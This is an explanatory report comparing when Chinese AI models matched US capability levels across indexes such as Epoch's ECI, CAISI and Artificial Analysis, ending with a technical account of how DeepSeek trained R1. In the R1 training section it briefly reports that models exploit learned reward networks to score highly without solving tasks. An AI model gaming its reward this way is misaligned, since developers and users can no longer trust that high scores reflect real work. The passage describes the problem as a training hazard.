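# How long Chinese AI labs took to match US advances, capability by capability

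## What a catch-up lag is and how it is measured

Large language models are programs that learn from text to predict what comes next, and they can answer questions, write software and work through math problems. American companies, mainly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have set most of the records on tests of these models since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Chinese companies have usually reached the same scores some months later. A catch-up lag is the date of the first Chinese model that matches a given US model on a stated test, minus the date of the US model. The lag is negative if the Chinese model came first.

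Governments and investors closely watch estimates of the lag. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, Axios reported in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) that US policymakers had been taking comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. Estimates for spring 2026 alone range from two to ten months. Much of that spread comes from three choices analysts must make: which dates to subtract, which test to use to judge a match, and whether to include every Chinese model or only open-weight ones, whose trained parameters (the "weights") anyone can download and run.

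### Which dates go into the subtraction

A developer can demonstrate a model, open it to outside users and publish its weights on three different days. OpenAI announced o3, a model that works through a long chain of thought before it answers, on 20 December 2024. Outsiders could not use it until 16 April 2025, according to the model table from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The lag for any Chinese model that matched o3 is therefore 117 days longer if measured from the announcement instead of the release. The choice of date usually matters less for the Chinese model. Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to users on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights on 27 July, so measuring to the publication of the weights would add 11 days.

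All of these are public dates. Companies run their best models in-house before anyone else sees them, and outside analysts seldom know for how long.

A lag can be dated to the leader's release or to the follower's. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 matched several of its scores 4.3 months later, on 20 January 2025. Ihle and colleagues (2026), in *how far behind are open models*, assign this lag to January, the follower's date, because the lag behind a recent leading model can't be measured until another model matches it. If lags were dated to the leader's release, the latest months would contain only the gaps that closed quickly, and the follower would always seem to be speeding up.

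### Epoch AI's index and Raschka's day count

Epoch's measure of the US–China gap rests on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that combines many benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a score at the end. The trouble with benchmarks is that models max them out within a year to three, so no single one covers the whole period since 2023. Epoch's solution comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI fits this formula to all the results it has:

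performance(m, b) = σ(α_b [C_m − D_b])

Here C_m is the capability of model m, which becomes its ECI score, and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b. The slope α_b sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise as models improve. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. One version of the fit used 1,123 results from 147 models on 39 benchmarks. Some of the results came from Epoch's own runs and some from the developers. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. As an example of that 20-point difference, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 7% of a set of competition mathematics problems, and GPT-5, at its medium reasoning setting, solved 87%.

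The gap calculation then goes as follows.

1. For each country, list the models that had the highest ECI of any from that country on the day they came out.
2. Drop the earliest model on each list (Meta's LLaMA-65B for the US and Baichuan1-7B for China), since neither was likely to be at the true frontier.
3. For each day, take the best Chinese score so far, and look back to the last time the leading US model scored the same or lower. Scores within one point count as equal.
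4. Record the time in between as that day's gap, and average over all the days.

In January 2026, Epoch AI used this method to calculate a mean gap of seven months, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. The longest gap ran from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed it. By New Year 2026, no Chinese model had yet passed o3, which had been released more than eight months earlier.

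A gap of this kind grows by a day each day until a strong Chinese release shrinks it, and then it starts growing again. The average over all days therefore tends to be higher than the average lag on release days, even if both are based on the same scores.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) shows this effect with a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, counts the days from when a publicly available proprietary model first reached a given score to when the weights of a model with that score became public. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 64 days earlier. On 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, with the same score, but it was now 93 days behind. Both figures are correct, because the first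 is counted to the release date and the second to 3 December.

His choice of the weights date also matters for Kimi K3, which he puts at 95 days behind. That matches the gap between OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 on 23 April and the release of Kimi K3's weights on 27 July. Measured to the day people could first use Kimi K3, the lag would be 84 days.

The measured lag also depends on which models are counted. Raschka compares open-weight models from any country with closed ones. This comparison often stands in for the US–China one and is usually a decent substitute, but some open-weight models are American and some strong Chinese models are closed. Meta's Llama series led the open-weight category before the Chinese labs took over, and customers can reach Alibaba's Qwen3-Max only through Alibaba's servers. Epoch AI at one point put the average open-weight lag at three months, and has put it at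 four months for the period since January 2026, against seven for Chinese models since 2023. Part of the discrepancy comes from the different periods, because the Chinese average includes the long wait for a match to GPT-4. When Ihle and colleagues reran their analysis on Chinese open-weight models alone, they got basically the same results for the period since July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1, and notably larger gaps before it.

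*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that every benchmark belongs to the era that produced it, and that plotting one continuous trend across all these years is a mistake. It splits the history into early scaling, reasoning and agentic eras, chooses a few benchmarks that defined each one, and measures how long open models took to catch the first closed model of that era. This fits how the field has moved, with a US lab jumping ahead and the others then working out how it did so. But the method depends on judgments about where an era begins and which tests defined it, and Cloutier, Kan and colleagues say they relied on "a combination of personal taste and popularity". *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) makes a more basic objection, that a single "distance" hides which capabilities the followers have matched, since a lab can be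 two months behind in mathematics and a year behind in hacking.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro: two months behind, or eight

The US government has its own yardstick. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, treats each model as a student and each benchmark task as an exam question. It gives every model a capability θ and every question a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of a correct answer is

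p = σ(θ − δ)

If θ equals δ, the model succeeds half the time. If θ is one unit above δ, it succeeds 73% of the time, and if two units above, 88%. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the whole grid of right and wrong answers. Unlike Epoch's formula, this one has no slope and applies to single questions rather than whole benchmarks. CAISI then rescales θ so that a 200-point increase triples a model's odds of solving a given task. It sets the weights in advance, giving equal weight to five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a domain.

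DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 24 April 2026. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own technical report, it was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out 78 and 50 days earlier. CAISI (2026) put it level with GPT-5, which had come out 260 days earlier, so its measured lag was about two months or about eight, depending on the evaluation.

CAISI's detailed scores show how both can be true. V4 Pro kept up with Opus 4.6 in mathematics and the natural sciences, scoring 97% to Opus 4.6's 92% on one set of competition problems and 90% to 91% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. It trailed on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles (46% to 63%), on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hacking challenges (32% to 46%), and on PortBench, a CAISI test in which a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language. Overall, V4 Pro got 800 points, Opus 4.6 got 999 and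 GPT-5.5, the newest US model in the comparison, got 1260. By CAISI's formula, the 460-point gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 means that GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of solving a given task.

Two of those three weak spots are on tests that the public cannot see. CAISI built PortBench and keeps it private, and it used ARC puzzles that the ARC Prize Foundation holds back, though some outside companies may have seen them. Held-out benchmarks like these are useful because a developer cannot have trained on their questions, even by accident. CAISI also committed to its list of benchmarks before it saw any results. DeepSeek had no reason to do the same when choosing what to put in its own report.

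Brand and Lambert (2026) point out in *Latest open artifacts (#21)* that those three tests produce most of the gap, and they object to each one. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only part of the hacking set and estimated the rest with its statistical model, PortBench is private, and CAISI scored the ARC puzzles differently from the public leaderboard. These tests also count heavily because CAISI weights subject areas equally. Hacking and abstract reasoning have one benchmark each, so each of those benchmarks is worth a fifth of the total, and PortBench is worth half of another fifth. If the weights apply to the nine benchmarks that CAISI ran on V4 Pro, the three tests make up half the result.

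Brand and Lambert also object that CAISI gave every model the same simple tools and a fixed budget of tokens (the word pieces that models read and write), whereas developers train their models to work inside elaborate coding programs such as Anthropic's Claude Code. The objection seems right to me about the models' absolute ability, but it is less clear that the setup favors one country. Brand thinks the open models are closer to the closed ones than the tests suggest, while Lambert thinks the gap is larger than Brand does.

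CAISI partly addressed the charge of unfairness by holding tools and budgets constant across models and by reproducing DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond score to rule out running the model badly. Ihle and colleagues provide a better reply because they did not use CAISI's data. They collected 17 benchmarks, eight private and nine public, and measured how long open models took to reach each score that a closed model had reached. Open models were eight to ten months behind on the private tests and four to six months behind on the public ones. One would expect this pattern if developers train, deliberately or not, on material that resembles the public tests.

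Two problems would make the gap on private tests look bigger than it is. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through third-party hosts, which sometimes serve a slightly broken version. OpenAI also had some access to FrontierMath, one of the private mathematics sets. CAISI's reports, meanwhile, come from a government with an interest in the result. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, carried a statement by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that "American AI dominates".

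Still, Epoch's index, which was not designed around V4 Pro, gives a result close to CAISI's. In its September 2026 data, V4 Pro has an ECI of 149.24, within a point of GPT-5. Two slightly older Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, score a little higher than V4 Pro. Eight months is therefore a reasonable estimate of V4 Pro's lag on unfamiliar tasks, but it may overstate the lag of the best Chinese model at the time.

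### Percentages and error bars

News reports often give the gap as a percentage. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which had the best US model 2.7% ahead in March 2026. Such figures are usually based on Arena, a public site where people see two anonymous answers to the same question and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings, much as chess federations do with game results. Its formula is close to CAISI's, but it uses the rival model's rating in place of the question's difficulty and gives a model's chance of winning a vote.

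Only the difference between two ratings means anything in such a system. If the best US model has 1500 points and the best Chinese model has 1460, the gap is 2.7%, and voters should prefer the US model about 56% of the time. Subtracting 1000 points from every model would increase the gap to 8% without changing voters' preferences.

A percentage gap can't be converted into months without knowing how fast the leader's score is rising, and that rate varies between tests. Percentages also differ between sources. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence, a research arm of the news company, estimated the gap at 9% in May 2026 and at an average of 10% to 15% over the year before. Stanford's 2.7% estimate falls within that same year.

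ECI scores can at least be converted to time, but the resulting lag is imprecise. In Epoch AI's January 2026 data, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.60, with an interval from 140.97 to 147.18. Epoch calculates such intervals by resampling its benchmark results many times, refitting its statistical model each time and keeping the middle 90% of the results. It estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, so this interval's width of 6.2 points corresponds to a little over five months. That is nearly as long as the average lag, and it doesn't include the uncertainty in the US score.

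By September 2026 Epoch had more results for DeepSeek-V3.2, and its score had risen to 146.47, with an interval half as wide. The model had been 2.2 points behind o3 in January but was 0.6 behind in September, which counts as a match under Epoch's one-point rule. Whether DeepSeek caught up with o3 in December 2025 therefore depends on which version of the table is used.

The conversion from points to months is only rough. Epoch estimates that open-weight models have trailed by an average of eight points and four months since January 2026, but at 14 points a year, it would take nearly seven months to gain eight points. The error bars are wider still when a model has been tested on few tasks. CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), had to base Kimi K3's overall score for hacking skills on one benchmark of 41 tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi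 K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) warns that the model's uncertainty interval is larger than other models' for that reason.

### The developers, and why the Chinese ones publish their weights

The main US developers are OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Elon Musk's xAI (Grok) and Meta (Llama, and more recently Muse). The best-known Chinese developer is DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund. Alibaba makes Qwen, Moonshot AI makes Kimi, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) makes GLM, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, makes Doubao. MiniMax, Tencent and the phone maker Xiaomi also release competitive models. After testing Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, CAISI noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were at their country's frontier.

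Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, and the leading US ones are closed. OpenAI and Anthropic earn their money by selling access to models that nobody else has, so they would give away a lot by publishing their weights. Cloutier and colleagues describe the fear that good, cheap open models would turn the business into a commodity and destroy their profit margins.

A company that is a few months behind gives away much less by releasing its model's weights, and it gains users. Businesses and governments can run an open-weight model on their own machines and adapt it, which probably matters most to foreign customers who would not send their data to a Chinese server. Other firms can also serve the model on their own chips, which helps when US labs have far more computing power. The strategy has succeeded in attracting attention. NIST found that downloads of DeepSeek's models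 rose nearly 1,000% between January and the fall of 2025.

There are exceptions to this division. Alibaba keeps its Max models closed, and OpenAI published the weights of a smaller model, gpt-oss, in August 2025. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, notes that the open models people argued about were almost always Meta's until Chinese labs displaced them in the year to February 2026. In October 2026 Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, ran a piece on Meta under the line "US open weights are back!", and on 1 December Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model. Raschka rated Ergo the best American open-weight model and put it about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro.

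## General language models: from GPT-4 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022. Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, unveiled its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023. That lag of under four months only measures how fast Baidu could build a similar product. A chatbot can run on a much weaker model, so deciding whether Baidu had matched OpenAI requires scores for both models on the same test.

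On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the wait was much longer. In Epoch AI's January 2026 data, GPT-3.5 Turbo, from the family of models that first powered ChatGPT, scores 116.62. The first Chinese model to reach that level was Yi-34B, which the start-up 01.AI released on 2 November 2023, 11 months after ChatGPT. Alibaba's Qwen-14B, released five weeks earlier, scored about five points below GPT-3.5 Turbo. Epoch tested later versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, so if OpenAI improved the model after launch, 11 months is an overestimate.

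### GPT-4 and the 14-month wait

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Its technical report listed exam and benchmark scores but left out the model's size, architecture, training data, training method and computing budget. OpenAI gave competition and safety as its reasons. Rivals therefore learned very little from the report about how to build such a model.

Epoch dates the first Chinese model to pass GPT-4 to May 2024 without naming it. Judging by its table, the model appears to be DeepSeek-V2, released on 7 May, 420 days after GPT-4. DeepSeek-V2 scored slightly lower than GPT-4 (125.54 against 125.76), a tie under Epoch's one-point rule. Without that rule, the first Chinese model to pass GPT-4 was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B in September 2024, with a score of 129.26, and the lag becomes 18 months.

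Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, scored 126.57, or 1.03 points more than DeepSeek-V2. If DeepSeek-V2 had scored a few hundredths of a point higher, it would have counted under the one-point rule as a match for a two-month-old US model. The best US scores had barely risen in the year after GPT-4, so a tiny difference in score could correspond to a year between releases. The 14 months are a fair measure of how long GPT-4 went unmatched, but a poor guide to how far behind DeepSeek was by the end.

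DeepSeek also matched GPT-4 with much less computation. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 arithmetic operations to train GPT-4 and that DeepSeek used about 1.0 × 10^24 to train V2, around a twentieth as many.

### Matches since GPT-4

The table below continues the series on ECI. All dates are public release dates, and matches are defined by Epoch's one-point rule. The first four rows use Epoch's January 2026 scores, and the next two use its May 2026 scores. The last row uses an outside estimate of Kimi K3's score, which the next part of this section explains.

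| US model | Released | First Chinese match | Released | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (ChatGPT) | 30 Nov 2022 | Yi-34B | 2 Nov 2023 | 11.1 |
| GPT-4 | 14 Mar 2023 | DeepSeek-V2 | 7 May 2024 | 13.8 |
| o1-preview | 12 Sep 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 20 Jan 2025 | 4.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 Mar 2025 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | 25 Jul 2025 | 4.0 |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 Dec 2025 | 7.5 |
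| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 31 Mar 2026 | 7.8 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | Kimi K3 | 16 Jul 2026 | 5.3 |

The lag fell sharply with the release of R1, then roughly doubled in the second half of 2025. Four consecutive Chinese flagship models, from Qwen3 in July to DeepSeek-V3.2 in December, scored between 144.6 and 145.3 in the January data. Over the same months, the best US score rose by more than six points, to 153.99 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

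One of those four was Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released on 6 November 2025. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at that date, though only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 from August. Its lag behind US models depended heavily on the subject. On one mathematics exam it scored 93%, slightly ahead of GPT-5, released three months earlier. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real bugs in open-source software, it solved 56%, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released five and a half months earlier, had solved 67%.

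The two kinds of index moved further apart in spring 2026. DeepSeek V4 Pro was two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose and eight months behind on CAISI's. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, shows the same split between two non-government indexes. A forum comment from that April, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, pointed out that K2.6 scored 54 on the Artificial Analysis index, while Claude Opus 4.6, released 74 days earlier, scored 53. On ECI, K2.6 scored 151.60 in Epoch AI's May data, well below Opus 4.6 (155.28) and even Gemini 3 Pro (153.45), which Google had released five months before K2.6.

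### Kimi K3: six weeks behind, or five months

Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which made it by far the largest open-weight model, almost twice the size of DeepSeek's V4. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) calculated K3's lag on two indexes using the same procedure, which makes it the cleanest comparison available.

Since two models rarely score exactly the same, scaling01 finds the US models just above and just below K3 and counts the days between their releases and K3's. On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 came third, just below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released 37 days earlier, and just above Claude Opus 4.8, released 49 days earlier. That is a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months. On ECI, K3 fell between GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months.

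Epoch had not yet scored K3, so the second figure depends on an estimate. scaling01 first converted K3's Artificial Analysis score into ECI points, using models that had scores on both indexes, and got 158.3. When Epoch's first test results for K3 came out, scaling01 recalculated from those and Moonshot's reported scores and got 155.5, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. Epoch says the frontier rises 14 points a year, so the revision equals more than two months of progress. The difference between the indexes is only somewhat bigger.

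The indexes give different results because they emphasize different skills. Artificial Analysis chooses its tests and weights by hand, and scaling01 estimates that agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of its index. Moonshot had concentrated on those skills. Of the 35 benchmarks in its own announcement, 24 tested vision or agent work and none tested long documents or advanced mathematics. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. ECI gives more weight to hard mathematics, where K3 trailed a seven-month-old OpenAI model. scaling01 therefore takes the Artificial Analysis index to measure everyday usefulness and ECI to measure general ability. That seems fair, and it means that K3 can have been nearly level in office work while months behind in mathematics.

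### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the daily growth of the lag

For three months after K3, Chinese labs released mostly small, fast models. She Zongming (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a column for the Chinese site Phoenix, writes that American models came to hold nearly all the leading places on the main rankings. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol in September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and Google followed with Gemini 4 Argon. Chinese readers were asking whether their own labs were finished.

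Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, describes it as a post-trained version of K3, meaning that Moonshot trained the existing model further instead of building a new one. On launch day, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that it scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, three points behind Opus 5.5. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 each scored 53.

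Raschka found a 64-day lag for K3.1 Pro using Artificial Analysis's separate Progress Index, which keeps a common scale over time. That count ends on 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights. The lag was 52 days if counted to the day people could first use the model.

A model's measured lag grows by one day every day after its release, because its score does not change. K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out on 27 July and 194 days behind on 3 November. The lag of the best open-weight model may have been shorter by then if a stronger one, perhaps Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, had come out in between. K3.1 Pro cut the lag to 64 days on 4 November, and by 3 December it had grown to 93.

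The gap in points changed in the same way. According to She, Artificial Analysis expected the release of K3.1 Pro's weights to cut the gap between the best open and closed models from 12 points to 3. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported on 4 December that K3.1 Pro trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had come out in the meantime. Artificial Analysis also sometimes revises its index, which may explain part of the change.

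The same article mistakenly says that Kimi reached the US level "within 93 days". The score Kimi matched was 93 days old on 3 December, but Moonshot had published the weights a month earlier.

### Why the late-2026 figures disagree

The following estimates were all in circulation in the second half of 2026.

| Source | What it compares | Period or date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models, ECI | 2023 to January 2026 | 7 months on average |
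| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, ECI | 1 January to 28 May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| UK AI Security Institute | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro against closed models | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 and US models, ECI | 16 July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 and US models, Artificial Analysis | 16 July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models, Progress Index | 4 November 2026 | 64 days |
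| Raschka | The same | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | Chinese and US models | June 2026 | 6% |
| Stanford AI Index | Best Chinese and best US model | March 2026 | 2.7% |

*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) gives Epoch AI's latest figure for the gap, published on 29 May, before K3 existed. The four-month average uses a lenient definition of catching up. An open model counts as level with a closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of Epoch's resampled refits of the index. Epoch calculates that the average rises to six months if the open model's score must actually be higher. It thinks both figures may be too low, because open models do worse on private tests and US labs don't always release their best models.

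The UK AI Security Institute's estimate overlaps with Epoch's. NDTV reports that the institute found Chinese models four to seven months behind in 2026, compared with six to ten for most of 2025.

The percentages describe earlier months than their headlines suggest. In late July, ChinaTechNews reported Bloomberg Intelligence's 6% gap as a record low. It credited Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which had topped a global ranking for coding agents. In October, China Daily reported a gap of around 3%, also "the lowest on record", but the Stanford figure behind it dates from March. Neither number includes the US models released in September, and the two come from different tests, so the drop from 6% to 3% isn't a trend.

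A technology journalist wrote in October that K3 had cut the gap from more than a year to about four months. The four-month figure agrees with Epoch and the British institute, but "more than a year" has little support, because even CAISI's harsh estimate for V4 Pro was eight months. On 27 November, Tom's Hardware ran a headline that Chinese models may fall behind by up to nine months. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) warns there about what export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on copying could do. The nine-month figure is a forecast, so it isn't comparable with Raschka's 93 days.

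### Has the lag shrunk?

The lag behind US models shrank from 14 months to about four between May 2024 and January 2025, and every measure that goes back that far shows a large drop. After that, the measures disagree. On ECI, the lag at release rose from four months to nearly eight, then fell to about five, with no clear trend. In Raschka's series it fell steadily, from 130 days for R1 to 95 for K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro.

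scaling01 fitted trend lines to both kinds of index in July and got opposite forecasts. On the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese models were improving faster than American ones and would overtake them in late 2027. On ECI they would never catch up. Anthropic's models were gaining 18 ECI points a year even without its strongest one, compared with 16 for Z.ai's and 14 for both OpenAI's and Moonshot's. Trend lines through a handful of releases are fragile, but the disagreement fits what the indexes contain. Chinese labs have been closing in fastest on agent and coding tasks, which developers can practice on directly, and more slowly on the rest.

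The measured gap also depends heavily on the date. On the Artificial Analysis index, China was three points behind in late October and 11 or 12 behind in early December. The gap is smallest right after a Moonshot or DeepSeek flagship release and largest after a run of American releases. Chinese labs kept releasing models in November, but cost was a large part of their appeal. Xinhua's *11月全球AI发展盘点* (2026), the state news agency's survey of the month, says that Alibaba's new Qwen4-Max uses 35% fewer tokens than its predecessor at a high reasoning setting and costs about 60% less per task.

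### The wait for a match to Claude Mythos Preview

The lags above are measured back from a Chinese release. Another approach is to start from a strong US model and forecast when a Chinese model will match it. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations on 7 April 2026, and its employees had been using a version since 24 February. scaling01 converts Anthropic's capability score for Mythos into an ECI of 161, with a 90% interval from 158 to 166. From the trend of the best Chinese models, scaling01 expected a match around 7 March 2027, 11 months after the April release. The trend for Moonshot's models alone gave 23 December 2026.

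K3.1 Pro may have beaten that forecast. It scores above Claude Fable 5 on Raschka's index, and scaling01 puts Fable 5 at 160 on ECI, almost level with Mythos. If K3.1 Pro also beat Mythos on ECI, the lag would be 199 days, or six and a half months. That estimate is probably too low, because K3 and K2.6 both lagged several months more on ECI than on the Artificial Analysis index.

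## Reasoning models after o1

The measured lag shrank most when DeepSeek's R1 passed OpenAI's o1-preview. OpenAI had released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. It was trained to write out a long chain of thought before answering. Epoch AI estimates that the best models without this training gain about six ECI points a year, less than half the pace of reasoning models. A lab that could not build a reasoning model would have stopped being competitive within a year or so. Chinese labs showed their first reasoning model 69 days after o1-preview's release.

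### What OpenAI showed and what it hid

Researchers found in 2022 that adding a phrase like "Let's think step by step" to a prompt improves a model's answers. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, described o1 as a specialized extension of this technique. OpenAI added reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes the attempts that earn a high reward more likely. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 learned in this way to break hard steps into simpler ones, correct its mistakes and change approach when one failed.

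That day OpenAI published scores for o1-preview, which people could use immediately, and o1, which was not ready. On the 2024 AIME contests, 15-question mathematics tests for strong high school students, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o got 9% of the questions right, o1-preview 45% and o1 74%. On GPQA Diamond, the test of graduate-level science, the three scored 51%, 73% and 77%. The gains were concentrated in technical subjects. OpenAI's human judges preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o by a wide margin for data analysis, coding and math, but not for some ordinary language tasks.

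OpenAI also published two graphs of o1's AIME accuracy, one showing that it rises with the amount of reinforcement learning and the other that it rises with the computing power the finished model spends on thinking before it answers. The second graph attracted more attention because it meant a lab could get better answers from a model it had already trained. Asking an ordinary model many times doesn't have the same effect. When OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers from GPT-4o, its AIME score rose only from 9% to 13%. The 64 attempts are independent, so the model can't use one to catch a mistake in another.

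The post left out nearly everything a rival would need to copy the method, including what OpenAI rewarded, which problems it trained on, how large the model was and which algorithm it used. It included several sample chains of thought from o1-preview, but users saw only a summary written by the model. OpenAI said it hid the raw reasoning partly because it wanted to monitor it for signs of manipulation, and so could not also train it to be presentable. It also cited "competitive advantage."

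Outsiders made a good guess at the rest. *o1 a technical primer* argued that o1 had learned to search for solutions inside its own chain of thought, which was the simplest approach, rather than running a separate search program. If that was right, a competent lab with a strong base model had most of what it needed to build a similar model.

### From R1-Lite to R1

DeepSeek released R1-Lite-Preview on its chat site on 20 November 2024, 69 days after o1-preview. DeepSeek (2024) announced that the model matched o1-preview on AIME and on MATH, another set of competition problems, and published a graph showing that its AIME scores rose as it reasoned at greater length. The Decoder's *First open source alternative to OpenAI's o1 comes from China* noted that users could read the reasoning as the model produced it. *Reasoning Revealed* reported that DeepSeek had built the model on a smaller base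 model than its 236-billion-parameter V2.5.

The match was limited to certain tasks. *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights*, a forum post from the same day, rated DeepSeek's model ahead of o1-preview in math, about level in coding and behind in other tasks. The poster had thought Chinese companies were at least a year behind, but no longer knew what to think.

Alibaba followed with QwQ-32B-Preview on 28 November, 77 days after o1-preview, and published the weights. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that it scored 50% on AIME 2024 and 91% on MATH; o1-preview had scored 45% and 86%. On GPQA Diamond it scored 55%, 19 points behind o1-preview. One would expect this pattern, because a model with 32 billion parameters has much less room for scientific knowledge than a large one.

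DeepSeek released R1 and its weights on 20 January 2025. Moonshot published a paper on its own reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, the same month. R1's lag behind o1 depends on which OpenAI date it is measured from.

| What OpenAI did | Date | Days until R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Released o1-preview and published o1's first scores | 12 September 2024 | 130 |
| Put the full o1 into ChatGPT | 5 December 2024 | 46 |
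| Opened o1 to programmers through its API | 17 December 2024 | 34 |

DeepSeek compared R1 with the December API version of o1, released 34 days earlier. That gap is a poor guide to how long the work took, since R1-Lite was already out before customers could use the full o1. The 130 days between OpenAI's September announcement and R1's release are a better measure of the response to OpenAI's advance. That figure also applies to the full o1, because OpenAI published that model's scores in September, and R1 beat its reported 74% on AIME.

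### How DeepSeek trained R1

Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek described its method in detail. It trained two models, R1-Zero and R1, from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text.

R1-Zero is the cleaner experiment because DeepSeek gave it no worked examples of good reasoning. DeepSeek instructed the model only to think inside one pair of markers and then answer inside another. Fixed rules computed the reward from two equally weighted parts, accuracy and format. For accuracy, the rules compared the final answer to a math problem with the known one, or ran code against test cases. For format, they checked whether the model had put its reasoning inside the markers. The reward did not depend on the quality of the reasoning. DeepSeek did not use another neural network to compute the reward because, in long training runs, models find ways to get high scores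 from such a network without solving the problem.

The training algorithm is called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers had introduced earlier in 2024. For each question q, the model writes a group of G attempts, o_1 to o_G. R1-Zero's groups had 16. Each attempt gets a reward r_i, which the algorithm converts into an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts at a question are correct and earn 1, and the other 12 earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Training therefore needs problems that the model solves on some attempts but not all.

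The model's parameters θ then change so as to increase

J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σ_i ( min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i) − β D_i ) ]

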